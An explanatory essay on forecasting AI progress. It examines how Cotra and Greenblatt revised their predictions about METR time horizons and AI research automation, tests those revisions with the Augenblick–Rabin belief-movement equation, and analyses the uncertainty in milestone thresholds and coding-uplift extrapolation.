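Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but by March 2026 she considered the software engineering forecasts she had made in January much too conservative. She raised her forecast for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to over 100, and no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress.

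GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours lies between the January and March figures, but closer to January's. If we treat the March guess as a median of 100 hours with the same spread as in January, that result is 2.3 times as probable under the January forecast as under the March one. A smaller update to about 31 hours, which was justified given METR's measurement noise, would have been closer than either. This is only one outcome, METR has changed its tasks since, and a stronger model could still raise the figure before the year ends.

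Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has revised his forecast of when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development, first in one direction and then in the other. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put his probability of this happening by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from 25% at the beginning of the year. His probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%.

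He had thought very fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's level, that gives about 11 hours by September 2026. METR's later figure for GPT-6 Astra is more than three times that, though it was again measured on different tasks.

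Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026) put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%. Greenblatt based this revision partly on benchmark results, as several new models in a row had beaten his expectations. He also drew on private experiments in which AI agents had completed software projects that would take people many months, provided that the results were easy to check, and he expected a large increase in training compute. He warned that his guesses were unstable on reflection.

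### How far should a rational forecaster's beliefs move?

Going from 25% to 15% and back to 26% looks like indecision, but new evidence can produce the same sequence in someone who reasons perfectly. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a way to test for the difference. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that a forecaster gives a fixed event at time $t$. A rational forecaster can't expect to raise or lower it later, because a foreseeable change should happen immediately. The expected value of $\pi_{t+1}$ is therefore $\pi_t$, which gives

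$$E\big[(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\big] = E\big[\pi_{t+1}^2\big]-\pi_t^2 = \pi_t(1-\pi_t)-E\big[\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. By the equation, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the forecaster learns the answer, so the squared changes up to and including that point should add up on average to the initial $p(1-p)$. For a forecast that starts at 25%, that is 0.1875. If the average total over many forecasts is higher, the forecaster is probably overreacting, and if it is lower, probably underreacting.

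Greenblatt's three probabilities give these figures:

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 15% | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | −0.0500 |
| 15% to 26% | 0.0121 | −0.0649 | 0.0770 |
| Both | 0.0221 | −0.0049 | 0.0270 |

His beliefs moved more than his uncertainty fell, but this isn't evidence of a mistake. For a single revision, the difference simplifies to

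$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)(1-2\pi_t)$$

When a forecast starts below 50%, every increase therefore counts as too much movement and every decrease as too little, however good the reasons for the change. At exactly 50% the difference is always zero, so Greenblatt's move from 50% to 45% for 2033 is uninformative. The equation only has to hold on average across all the evidence that could have arrived, including evidence that didn't.

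Suppose that in August 2025 the coming evidence was going to justify a forecast of either 26% or 10%. For the average to be 15%, the chance of 26% had to be 31%. A perfectly rational forecaster would then make Greenblatt's sequence of forecasts almost a third of the time. In the other cases, the second revision would go from 15% to 10%, with a difference of −0.035, which makes the average difference for that revision exactly zero.

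Detecting a real fault takes many sequences. If a forecaster facing the same two possibilities always moved one and a half times as far as the evidence justified, and later corrected the error, the average difference would be about 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across sequences. Having an 80% chance of detecting this fault at the usual 5% level would take roughly 400 independent sequences. Different people's forecasts of the same event aren't independent, because they respond to the same news.

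The test also requires a fixed event, so it doesn't apply to the median dates in the AI Futures Project's table. The group changed both its milestone and its assumptions over time, and medians need not follow the equation anyway. Both forecasters' dates moved earlier three times in a row. This is only weak evidence that they react too slowly, as Mowshowitz says many people do, because three revisions would go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

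### When the milestone's score is a guess

A forecaster can track a benchmark almost perfectly and still predict the wrong date, because someone has to decide which score corresponds to the milestone. Suppose the time horizon doubles every $\tau$ months and the milestone is $N$ doublings away. Let $s_*$ and $s_0$ be the standard deviations, in doublings, of the required horizon and the present one, and $s_\tau$ the standard deviation of the doubling time. If the errors are independent,

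$$\text{sd}(t^*) \approx \sqrt{\tau^2\,(s_*^2+s_0^2)+N^2 s_\tau^2}$$

With illustrative values of $\tau = 4$, $N = 10$, $s_0 = 0.5$ and $s_\tau = 0.5$, and a required horizon that is uncertain by 2.5 doublings, the standard deviation of the date is 11.4 months. Perfect knowledge of the trend would reduce it only to 10 months. An uncertainty of 2.5 doublings around one working year runs from about two months to nearly six years, which isn't unreasonable for something nobody has observed.

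New benchmark results provide little information about the required horizon. They rule out a value only if models pass it and the milestone still hasn't arrived. Under the distribution above, reaching a horizon of 40 hours without the milestone rules out about 1% of the possibilities.

Greenblatt's forecasts include this gap explicitly. In August 2025 he thought that AI would need about two more years to automate research engineering after it could do month-long benchmark tasks with 80% reliability, and longer still to automate research as a whole. He had also expected time horizons to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite, but in his spring post he put the ratio at around 20. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons looked two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Horizons on the two kinds of work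 therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about two years of progress if horizons double every four months.

In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected this later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about the milestone if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

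In August the AI Futures Project tried to avoid the problem by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the uplift is now $U_0$, the milestone requires $U_*$, and $U-1$ doubles every $\tau$ months, the wait is

$$\tau\log_2\frac{U_*-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which together put the milestone 21 months away. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The milestone is much easier to place on this scale, but the present uplift is much harder to measure. Using a present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff, shortens the wait to 13 months, while using 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, lengthens it to more than 44.

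The group also fitted AI companies' revenue to their models' capabilities and extrapolated the fit. All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the dates they implied, which is some protection against choosing a convenient answer. But the same person made all the guesses, including what level of revenue or time horizon the milestone requires, and the group acknowledges that its members may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.
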